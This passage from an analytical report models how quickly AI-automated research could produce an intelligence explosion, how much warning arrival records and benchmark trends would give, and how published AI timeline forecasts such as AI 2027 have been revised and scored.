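Feedback with a delay reaches the nearest threshold slightly later than steady growth does, because ideas get harder to find immediately but the better AI researchers arrive three months later. For more distant thresholds, feedback still brings the date forward by months or years. The delay roughly doubles the wait for nine doublings, but they still happen sooner than they would at a steady rate.

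### What uncertainty about r does to the date

Li and colleagues put the chance that r exceeds 1 at 74 per cent, which leaves a 26 per cent chance that no explosion ever happens. If r does exceed 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 7 per cent chance of more than ten years. The overall chance of an explosion within 17.3 months of full automation is therefore 37 per cent. These figures use the smooth equation without a delay. Li and colleagues stress that the distribution is only an illustration. It matches the interval for just one of the three fields.

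The long waits come from values of r barely above 1, where growth accelerates very slowly. The table shows the explosion time and the time to a threshold nine doublings away for several values of r, with β fixed at 1.01.

| r | Time to explosion | Time to nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | never | 8.9 years |
| 1.00 | never | 3.4 years |
| 1.01 | 54 years | 3.3 years |
| 1.10 | 5.4 years | 2.5 years |
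| 1.39 | 17 months | 15 months |
| 2.09 | 6 months | 6 months |

These long waits make the average explosion time infinite. Under Li and colleagues' distribution, if r exceeds 1, the chance that the explosion has not happened after t months is about 8.7/t for large t, or 3.6 per cent after twenty years and 1.4 per cent after fifty. The median is therefore a better single summary than the mean.

The time to nine doublings, by contrast, is almost the same for r = 0.99 as for r = 1.01, although those values lie on opposite sides of the condition for an explosion. This is because growth slightly faster than exponential takes a long time to diverge from growth slightly slower than exponential. Larger differences in r matter much more, and raising it from 0.7 to 2 shortens the wait from nearly nine years to six months. The average wait is also finite, because even values of r well below 1 give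 a finite date.

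## How much warning the arrivals themselves can give

If r is above 1, improvements should arrive faster and faster, so an observer who recorded every one might hope to see an explosion coming. Li and colleagues calculate how much this ideal observer could learn about the explosion's date and about whether the arrival rate is rising at all.

### The time left

If each improvement doubles capability, ε is 0.39 and the observer knows both, the expected time left until the explosion is 4.22 times the expected wait for the next improvement. Li and colleagues prove that this ratio holds at every moment, whatever has happened so far. Each improvement shortens all later expected waits by the same factor, so the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole. Because the waits are memoryless, the ratio also holds partway through a wait.

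The table applies it to the earlier example, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average.

| Doublings so far | Expected wait for the next | Average time left | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 3 | 2.0 months | 8.4 months | 4.3 to 14.2 months |
| 6 | 0.9 months | 3.8 months | 1.9 to 6.3 months |
| 9 | 0.4 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months |

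The standard deviation shrinks in months, but in every row it is 37 per cent of the average time left. No forecast based on the arrivals can have a smaller typical error. An observer who starts out unsure of ε or the size of improvements can learn about them from the record, but the 37 per cent error would remain even if the observer knew both exactly.

The expected date also moves a lot. Each arrival makes it earlier by one expected wait, and each month without an arrival makes it later by a month. In the example, it starts at month 19. If the first doubling comes after one month, the expected date moves to month 15.5. If no doubling has come after six months, it moves to month 25.

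For a threshold at a finite level of capability, relative uncertainty about the time left grows as the threshold gets closer, because fewer waits remain to average out. The standard deviation is 40 per cent of the average time left with nine doublings to go, 59 per cent with three and 100 per cent with one.

### When a response has to start

Suppose a government needs twelve months to prepare a response and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing before the explosion. With doubling-sized improvements, there is a 5 per cent chance that the time left is less than 2.148 times the expected doubling time. The government therefore has to start while

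expected doubling time ≥ 12 / 2.148 = 5.59 months

In the example, the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, and a response begun then is already too late if it takes more than 9.7 months. A response begun three doublings later can take at most 4.3 months. A government that planned around the average time left would wait until the doubling time had fallen to 2.8 months, and would be too late in more than half of cases.

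The government has to start earlier when the improvements are larger. If we scale Li and colleagues' other results in the same way, it has to start while growth is equivalent to a doubling time of at least 3.5 months for 1 per cent improvements, and at least 7.8 months for tenfold ones.

Li and colleagues suggest tying plans to the current doubling time rather than to a calendar date. This is sensible if the model is right, but someone would have to measure the doubling time and know that the feedback has started. The calculation begins when AI does all AI research, so a government that acts before then has more time than the calculation gives.

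### Telling a rising rate from a steady one

An observer who doesn't know whether there is any feedback has to infer it from the waits between arrivals. Li and colleagues study a test of whether the arrival rate is constant or every arrival multiplies it by the same factor. To make the task as easy as they can, they assume the observer knows the initial rate and the size of the possible increase, sees the exact time of every arrival, and makes one decision after a fixed number of arrivals. The chance of error must be at most 5 per cent in either case.

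The logarithm of the arrival rate rises with each improvement by

ℓ = ε × ln(1 + h)

where h is the size of the improvement. For doublings, ℓ is 0.27, so each one raises the rate by 31 per cent. For 1 per cent improvements it is 0.0039, and each one raises the rate by only 0.4 per cent.

The first few waits provide almost no evidence, because the two possible rates have hardly diverged. After k arrivals their logarithms differ by kℓ, and the evidence from the next wait is roughly proportional to (kℓ)². Adding this up over n waits gives a total proportional to ℓ²n³. The observer can decide reliably once the total reaches a fixed level, so for small ℓ the number of arrivals needed is about

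n = 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

If ℓ is eight times smaller, the observer needs four times as many arrivals, but each improvement is also about eight times smaller, so together they amount to about half as much progress. Smaller improvements therefore give more warning, as the table shows for the same starting pace as before.

| Each improvement raises capability by | Arrivals needed | Average time to the decision | Average time left | 5th to 95th percentile of time left | Speed of progress by then |
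|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 months | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 months | 3 times |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 months | 11 times |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.6 months | 89 times |

With 1 per cent improvements, the observer can detect the acceleration while most of the expected time remains. With doublings, progress is already eleven times as fast as at the start by the time the observer can detect the acceleration, and about seven weeks remain. None of the rows leaves enough time for the twelve-month response.

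The observer can gain time by accepting a higher chance of error. At a 20 per cent chance of error, the formula gives about 83 arrivals for 1 per cent improvements, which leaves about 12 months on average. This trade-off might be worthwhile for a response that takes few resources and is easy to reverse.

### Why a real observer would do worse

Nobody knows the initial arrival rate exactly. An observer who has to estimate it from the same record can use only the relative lengths of the waits. Li and colleagues expect such an observer to need about 1.59 times as many arrivals as one who knows the rate, though they have not proved it. For 1 per cent improvements, the observer would need about 207 arrivals instead of 130, and would have 7.5 months left instead of 10.1.

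Not knowing ℓ is a more basic problem. A sufficiently small increase looks just like a constant rate, so no test with a fixed number of arrivals can reliably detect every possible increase. The observer has to choose the smallest increase worth detecting.

The test also assumes that the rate has been rising since the start of the record and that the observer checks only once. In practice, feedback would begin at an unknown date, and people would check for it repeatedly. Each check is another chance of a false alarm, so the 5 per cent error rate would no longer apply. Bursts of related improvements could also cause false alarms, because the test treats the waits as independent. Even if the test correctly detected a rising rate, it would not identify the cause, since faster growth in computing budgets could also raise the rate.

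The least realistic assumption is that the observer sees every improvement. Li and colleagues point out that real observers see manuscripts, experiments, model releases and incomplete checks of results. They show that no summary of the arrival record can beat the full record in this test. An observer with other information, such as how much of the research AI is doing, might still do better.

### Looking for acceleration in benchmark scores

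Without a record of improvements, researchers look for a bend in measured capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues test for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores of the best models. They estimate from the data where the lines meet, and report an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first.

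The test was tried on simulated data in which the pace of progress suddenly changed in 2027. Each simulated model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. With a realistic amount of noise, the test detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Fourfold and eightfold accelerations took almost as long to detect. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the realistic level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

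The test is fast but often raises false alarms. When the simulated pace did not change, it still indicated an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the conditions. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the test detected every one, only 40 per cent of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend treating an alarm only as a reason to investigate further.

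The test can also miss an acceleration just below its twofold threshold. On real data, it found that the pace had risen 1.95-fold in April 2024.

A sudden change of pace is also easier to detect than the gradual one that feedback would produce. In the smooth feedback equation, when progress is M times as fast as at the start, the time left is the original explosion time divided by M. In the 16.65-month example, the pace has doubled when 8.3 months remain. A test that needs two or three more months would leave five or six months of warning, assuming the index follows software quality closely.

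A stricter threshold leaves much less warning. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses one that requires progress to be at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. In the example, progress reaches that speed 3.3 months before the explosion, so the threshold would be met only about ten days before it. The paper argues that benchmarks can be used for such thresholds because they only have to capture how fast capabilities change, not their true level.

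### The accelerations reported in 2026

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight possible curves on four measures of capability, judging each curve mainly by how well it predicted the following six months. Three measures showed an acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit those three best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

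Several curves that keep bending upwards fitted almost as well as the pair of lines. The data could therefore establish that progress had sped up, but not whether it was still speeding up, which an observer would need to know to detect feedback. In a separate analysis of the best models since September 2024, Epoch AI found a straight line rising 14 index points a year.

The evidence for a further acceleration comes mainly from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on the company's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR got a wider range, reaching as low as 1.1, when it varied the analysis, so the choice of method adds more uncertainty than random error does. The estimate falls when it includes other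 companies' models, and METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

Even people with access to private data found it hard to say when the pace had doubled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version of its report, the company put its central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed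 the company's early-warning threshold. METR published this judgment almost four months after that date, a delay that would use up most of the warning in the example with 10 per cent improvements.

### What AI companies could record

The most useful evidence would be a dated log of every improvement a company adopts, with the gain from each at a fixed amount of computing power, like the log of the NanoGPT speedrun. An observer could use it to estimate the size of improvements, their arrival rate and any increase in that rate, instead of assuming them. Records of computing power and failed experiments would help show whether an increase came from feedback or from the company trying more ideas on more chips. The date each improvement entered use would show how long one round of the feedback loop takes.

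Some of this information exists. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave METR data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and the scores of unreleased models, along with forecasts for a future model. The public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that reading much harder to defend.

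Public releases are a poor substitute, partly because there are few of them. In the example with 1 per cent improvements, the ideal observer sees 130 arrivals in 6.6 months, while a company that releases a model every two months provides only three scores in that time. Each score is also noisy. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, is 5 points wide, or more than four months of progress at 14 points a year.

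Companies also choose when to release their models. Epoch AI had to adjust for this because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Todd warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a single strong release may reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that the company can't repeat. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the public loses three months of warning. That would leave about seven of the 10.1 months in the 1 per cent case, and none in the average case with doublings.

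A detailed log of improvements would give the earliest warning, but companies have most reason to keep it secret because it would help competitors. For example, METR reports that Anthropic described its redactions as removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders will therefore probably learn what such a log contains only through assessors whom the company allows to see it.

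## Forecast dates for superhuman systems under arrival and trend models

If a trend forecast and an arrival model start from the same inputs, any difference between their dates comes from the method.

### One set of inputs, two methods

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's coding staff, will arrive. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo assumed that such a system would need an 80 per cent time horizon of one year, down from three years in his previous forecast.

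In METR's November results, the best models had a 50 per cent horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was 5.5 times shorter than its 50 per cent horizon, and at the same ratio the best models' 80 per cent horizon would now be about seven hours. An 80 per cent horizon of a working year, or 2,000 hours, is about eight doublings away. METR finds very similar trends at 50 and 80 per cent, so the latest doubling time of 3.6 months should apply to both. Eight doublings take 29 months, so the trend crosses the threshold in February 2029, counting from mid-September 2026, the month of GPT-6 Astra's system card.

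This calculation assumes that later doublings are no harder than earlier ones. Nguyen and Fithian's results support this for tasks longer than 30 minutes, but none of their tasks took anywhere near a year.

For the arrival version, suppose each improvement is worth s doublings. To keep the same average pace, improvements must arrive once every 3.6 × s months. If the threshold requires k of them, the Erlang formulas give

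mean = 3.6 × s × k months, standard deviation = 3.6 × s × √k months

The first row of the table is a trend forecast in which the doubling time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The other rows treat the average pace as known.

| How the forecast treats progress | Improvements needed | Mean date | Standard deviation | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance by the end of 2027 |
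|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth trend, uncertain doubling time | none | February 2029 | 6 months | April 2028 to November 2029 | 1% |
| Arrivals worth a quarter of a doubling | 32 | February 2029 | 5 months | June 2028 to November 2029 | 0.1% |
| Arrivals worth one doubling | 8 | February 2029 | 10 months | November 2027 to August 2030 | 7% |
| Arrivals worth three doublings | 3 | May 2029 | 19 months | June 2027 to May 2032 | 18% |

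If improvements are small, the arrival model gives nearly the same forecast as the uncertain trend. If each improvement is three doublings, there is a real chance that systems cross the threshold in 2027, but they could also take until the 2030s. The mean in that row is three months later because the third improvement overshoots the threshold by a doubling.

Forecasters are usually unsure of both the pace and the arrival times. Adding the 20 per cent uncertainty about the pace to the three arrival rows raises their standard deviations to about 8, 12 and 20 months. The variances of independent errors add, so the larger error accounts for most of the total, and the uncertain pace makes little difference in the last row.

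### When the inputs matter more than the arrivals

Random arrivals matter most when the threshold is close. If it lies D doublings away, arrivals worth s doublings each give a relative standard deviation of √(s/D). This shrinks as D grows, because long and short waits tend to cancel out. An error in the doubling time doesn't cancel out, since it makes every doubling late or early by the same proportion. If the relative uncertainty in the doubling time is c, both sources contribute equally when

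D = s / c²

Uncertainty about the doubling time adds more to the spread of forecast dates than the random timing of improvements once the threshold is far enough away. If the doubling time is uncertain by 20 per cent, that distance is about 6 doublings when each improvement is a quarter of a doubling, 25 when each is one doubling and 75 when each is three. If it is uncertain by 50 per cent, the distance for improvements of one doubling falls to four doublings.

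Twenty per cent is about twice the statistical error in METR's doubling time for the period since 2023. But forecasters also disagree about which period to use, how long the horizon has to be and which tasks to measure. The next table shows how changing one input at a time moves the trend date from February 2029.

| Change to the inputs | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 months, the recent pace that Chan and colleagues use | 5 months earlier |
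| Doubling every 7 months, METR's original estimate | 27 months later |
| A horizon of three years instead of one | 6 months later |
| A success rate of 50 per cent instead of 80 | 9 months earlier |
| Human task times that take failed attempts into account, as ErnestScribbler calculates them | 1 to 2 months earlier |
| Horizons 33 times shorter, to match Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI | 18 months later |

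A return to METR's original pace would move the forecast date by more than the largest standard deviation in the first table. The uncertainty about real work is about as large as the effect of three-doubling improvements. Choosing the right improvement size is therefore not enough to give a reliable range.

The choice of tasks could matter even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts a 50 per cent horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. On those tasks, AI may already have passed a one-year threshold. But the paper predicts a 90 per cent horizon of hours or days, so someone who needs reliable work would give a much later date for passing that threshold.

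### The dates forecasters have published

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger group's views from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which it describes as the most recent large survey as of early 2026. The table shows these alongside two other forecasts from 2026.

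| Published | Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| September 2026 | Chan and colleagues | AI completes AI research projects that take people months | By mid-2028 (tentative) |
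| February 2026 | METR | AI can do more than 99% of AI research and development | Median in 2032, with most simulations in the early to mid-2030s |
| October 2025, from a 2023 survey | Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| October 2025, from the same survey | Sarma and colleagues | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

Averaging these dates would be meaningless because the milestones are so different. An AI that completes half of all months-long research projects might still be worse than people at many other tasks. The forecasts also have different conditions, since the two from November assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

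In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues rely heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they take to imply that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues estimate in several ways when AI will be able to replace the best human researchers. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertain parameters. Extending the growth in automation at Anthropic gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

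Their full model gives the earliest median, February 2027, when they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup. This date deserves some caution because, in August, even the group's most aggressive set of simulations gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speedup that large by November. Keeping the few simulations that matched the speedup doesn't fix whatever made the others wrong. The methods also share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it appears.

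None of these methods appears to include random arrivals, which could make late dates much more likely. For example, with a median of July 2027, eight months after the forecast, the chance that the system will not have arrived by the end of 2028 is 0.8 per cent if three equal improvements remain and 10 per cent if only one remains.

The group's August update includes a simpler calculation that shows how sensitive such dates are to their inputs. AI Futures Project defines coding uplift as the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. But Kokotajlo considered 1.04 a rough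 lower bound for the current uplift. Starting from 1.04 takes 8.9 doublings and moves the date to 2030.

The August update also reports that time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue all give similar dates for an Automated Coder. The forecasters found this encouraging but admitted they might have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views.

METR's date is several years later than those in the other forecasts published in 2026, partly because its model makes conservative assumptions about automation. The model also assumes that growth in computing power slows after 2029. The note gives the median as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another, and its author puts little weight on the exact date. The note came out nine months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

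Chan and colleagues extend METR's recent trend to tasks that take an expert several months. Newer measurements would bring their date forward. If "several months" means at least three working months, or about 500 hours, the threshold is 3.6 doublings above a 40-hour horizon. At the latest pace, AI would reach it around October 2027. This forecast is for a 50 per cent success rate on tasks like METR's, so it doesn't mean that AI could run most real research projects by then.

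The survey is the least useful guide to the next few years. Its respondents answered in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, which had a time horizon of four minutes. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. Sarma and colleagues note that a question's wording can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. The 69-year gap between the survey's two medians may partly reflect the time needed to put a new technology to use, but respondents who had thought both questions through probably would not have made it so large.

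### How the AI 2027 forecast changed

The AI Futures Project has publicly revised its dates several times, which makes it a useful case for judging this kind of forecast. The series began with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which AI progresses from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. Eli Lifland's, for example, was 2030 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder.

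The most likely year often comes before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. In the earlier example with three-doubling improvements, the most likely date is July 2028, the median is February 2029 and the mean is May 2029. The title made it easy for readers to mistake 2027 for the group's central forecast.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its model, and its median forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later. The shift came more from a change in modelling than from new data, because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before full automation. Lifland's own forecast for the Automated Coder had a median of mid-2032, with a 10 per cent chance by mid-2027 and a long tail of much later dates.

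The dates then moved earlier again. In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The August forecasts were slightly earlier still, and Kokotajlo gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would replace the best human researchers before 2029. In November, all the group's forecasters thought this likely in 2027. They changed their forecasts mostly because AI seemed to be speeding up research much more than their model had predicted, so the revision partly reversed the change they had made in December.

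Random arrivals at a known pace could hardly explain a revision this large. In the eight-doubling example, each unexpected doubling brings the date forward by 3.6 months, so moving it forward by a year would take more than three extra doublings in under three months. The forecasters had changed their estimate of the pace, the input that matters most for distant thresholds.

### How the forecasts have scored

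*AI 2027* made many predictions that people can check before superhuman AI arrives. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the scenario's 2027 events would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. The estimated pace rises to a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent when each prediction is counted separately instead of being averaged within categories first.

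Later data improved the score. In August, AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. It also listed some clear misses, such as the prediction that China would have consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the speedup from AI assistance was five months ahead of the scenario.

These grades come from people who helped write the forecast, and it does much worse on other measures. Naam compared the time horizons in the original scenario with those OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work. At 80 per cent success, the scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. A factor of 111 is nearly seven doublings, or two years at the latest pace. The scenario may therefore have predicted the pace of benchmark progress roughly correctly but greatly overestimated how much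 real work AI could do.

A narrower trend forecast allows a cleaner test. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50 per cent horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a 20th to 80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median because progress might have sped up. METR's November result was about 40 hours, at the top of the range, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

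The width of Cotra's range also left little room for large improvements. The median forecast required 2.3 doublings from January's five-hour horizon, and the range was 1.4 doublings wide. If random arrivals had been the only source of uncertainty, improvements of about 0.3 doublings each would have produced a range of that width, while improvements of one doubling each would have produced a range of roughly 2.5 doublings.

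No one seems to have published a score for the accuracy of an arrival model's forecasts of AI progress. Li and colleagues made no dated forecast to check, and it is too early to judge the forecasts by the Median Group and Davidson. Trend models of automated research are also hard to test. METR says that testing its simpler model on past data is probably not feasible, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

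### Why one history can't show that a wide range was right

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 90 per cent chance happen about 90 per cent of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, but AI can first cross a particular superhuman threshold only once. A forecaster whose 90 per cent ranges contain the outcome only 70 per cent of the time still has a 70 per cent chance of getting a single forecast right, and a 15 per cent chance of getting at least nine out of ten independent forecasts right.

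The date when AI crosses the threshold would provide a little evidence about the size of improvements. In the eight-doubling example, a crossing in February 2029, exactly on trend, is 3.4 times as likely if improvements are worth a quarter of a doubling each as if they are worth three doublings each. A forecaster who had thought the two sizes equally likely should then put 77 per cent on the smaller one. A crossing in May 2030 would instead be seven times as likely with the larger improvements.

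A late date could also mean that the forecaster assumed the wrong pace. Smooth progress with a doubling time of 5.5 months would reach the same threshold in May 2030. Telling a slow trend from a long wait for a large improvement requires looking at the path as well as the date. Under a slow trend, progress would fall steadily behind the forecast, while large improvements would leave long flat stretches between jumps.

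Forecasters can collect more evidence by predicting many smaller milestones, such as scores on individual benchmarks, but these outcomes are not independent because one new model or a shortage of chips can affect all of them. Fifty benchmark forecasts that all turn out too low in the same year may reflect a single mistake about the pace of progress. Repeated forecasts of the same milestone, like the AI Futures Project's quarterly updates, have a similar weakness because they will all be checked against the same date.

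Some forecasts may never be scored. Since August 2026, AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, nobody will observe when superhuman systems would otherwise have arrived. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses and recommend that independent institutions compare the influential models with outcomes as evidence accumulates.
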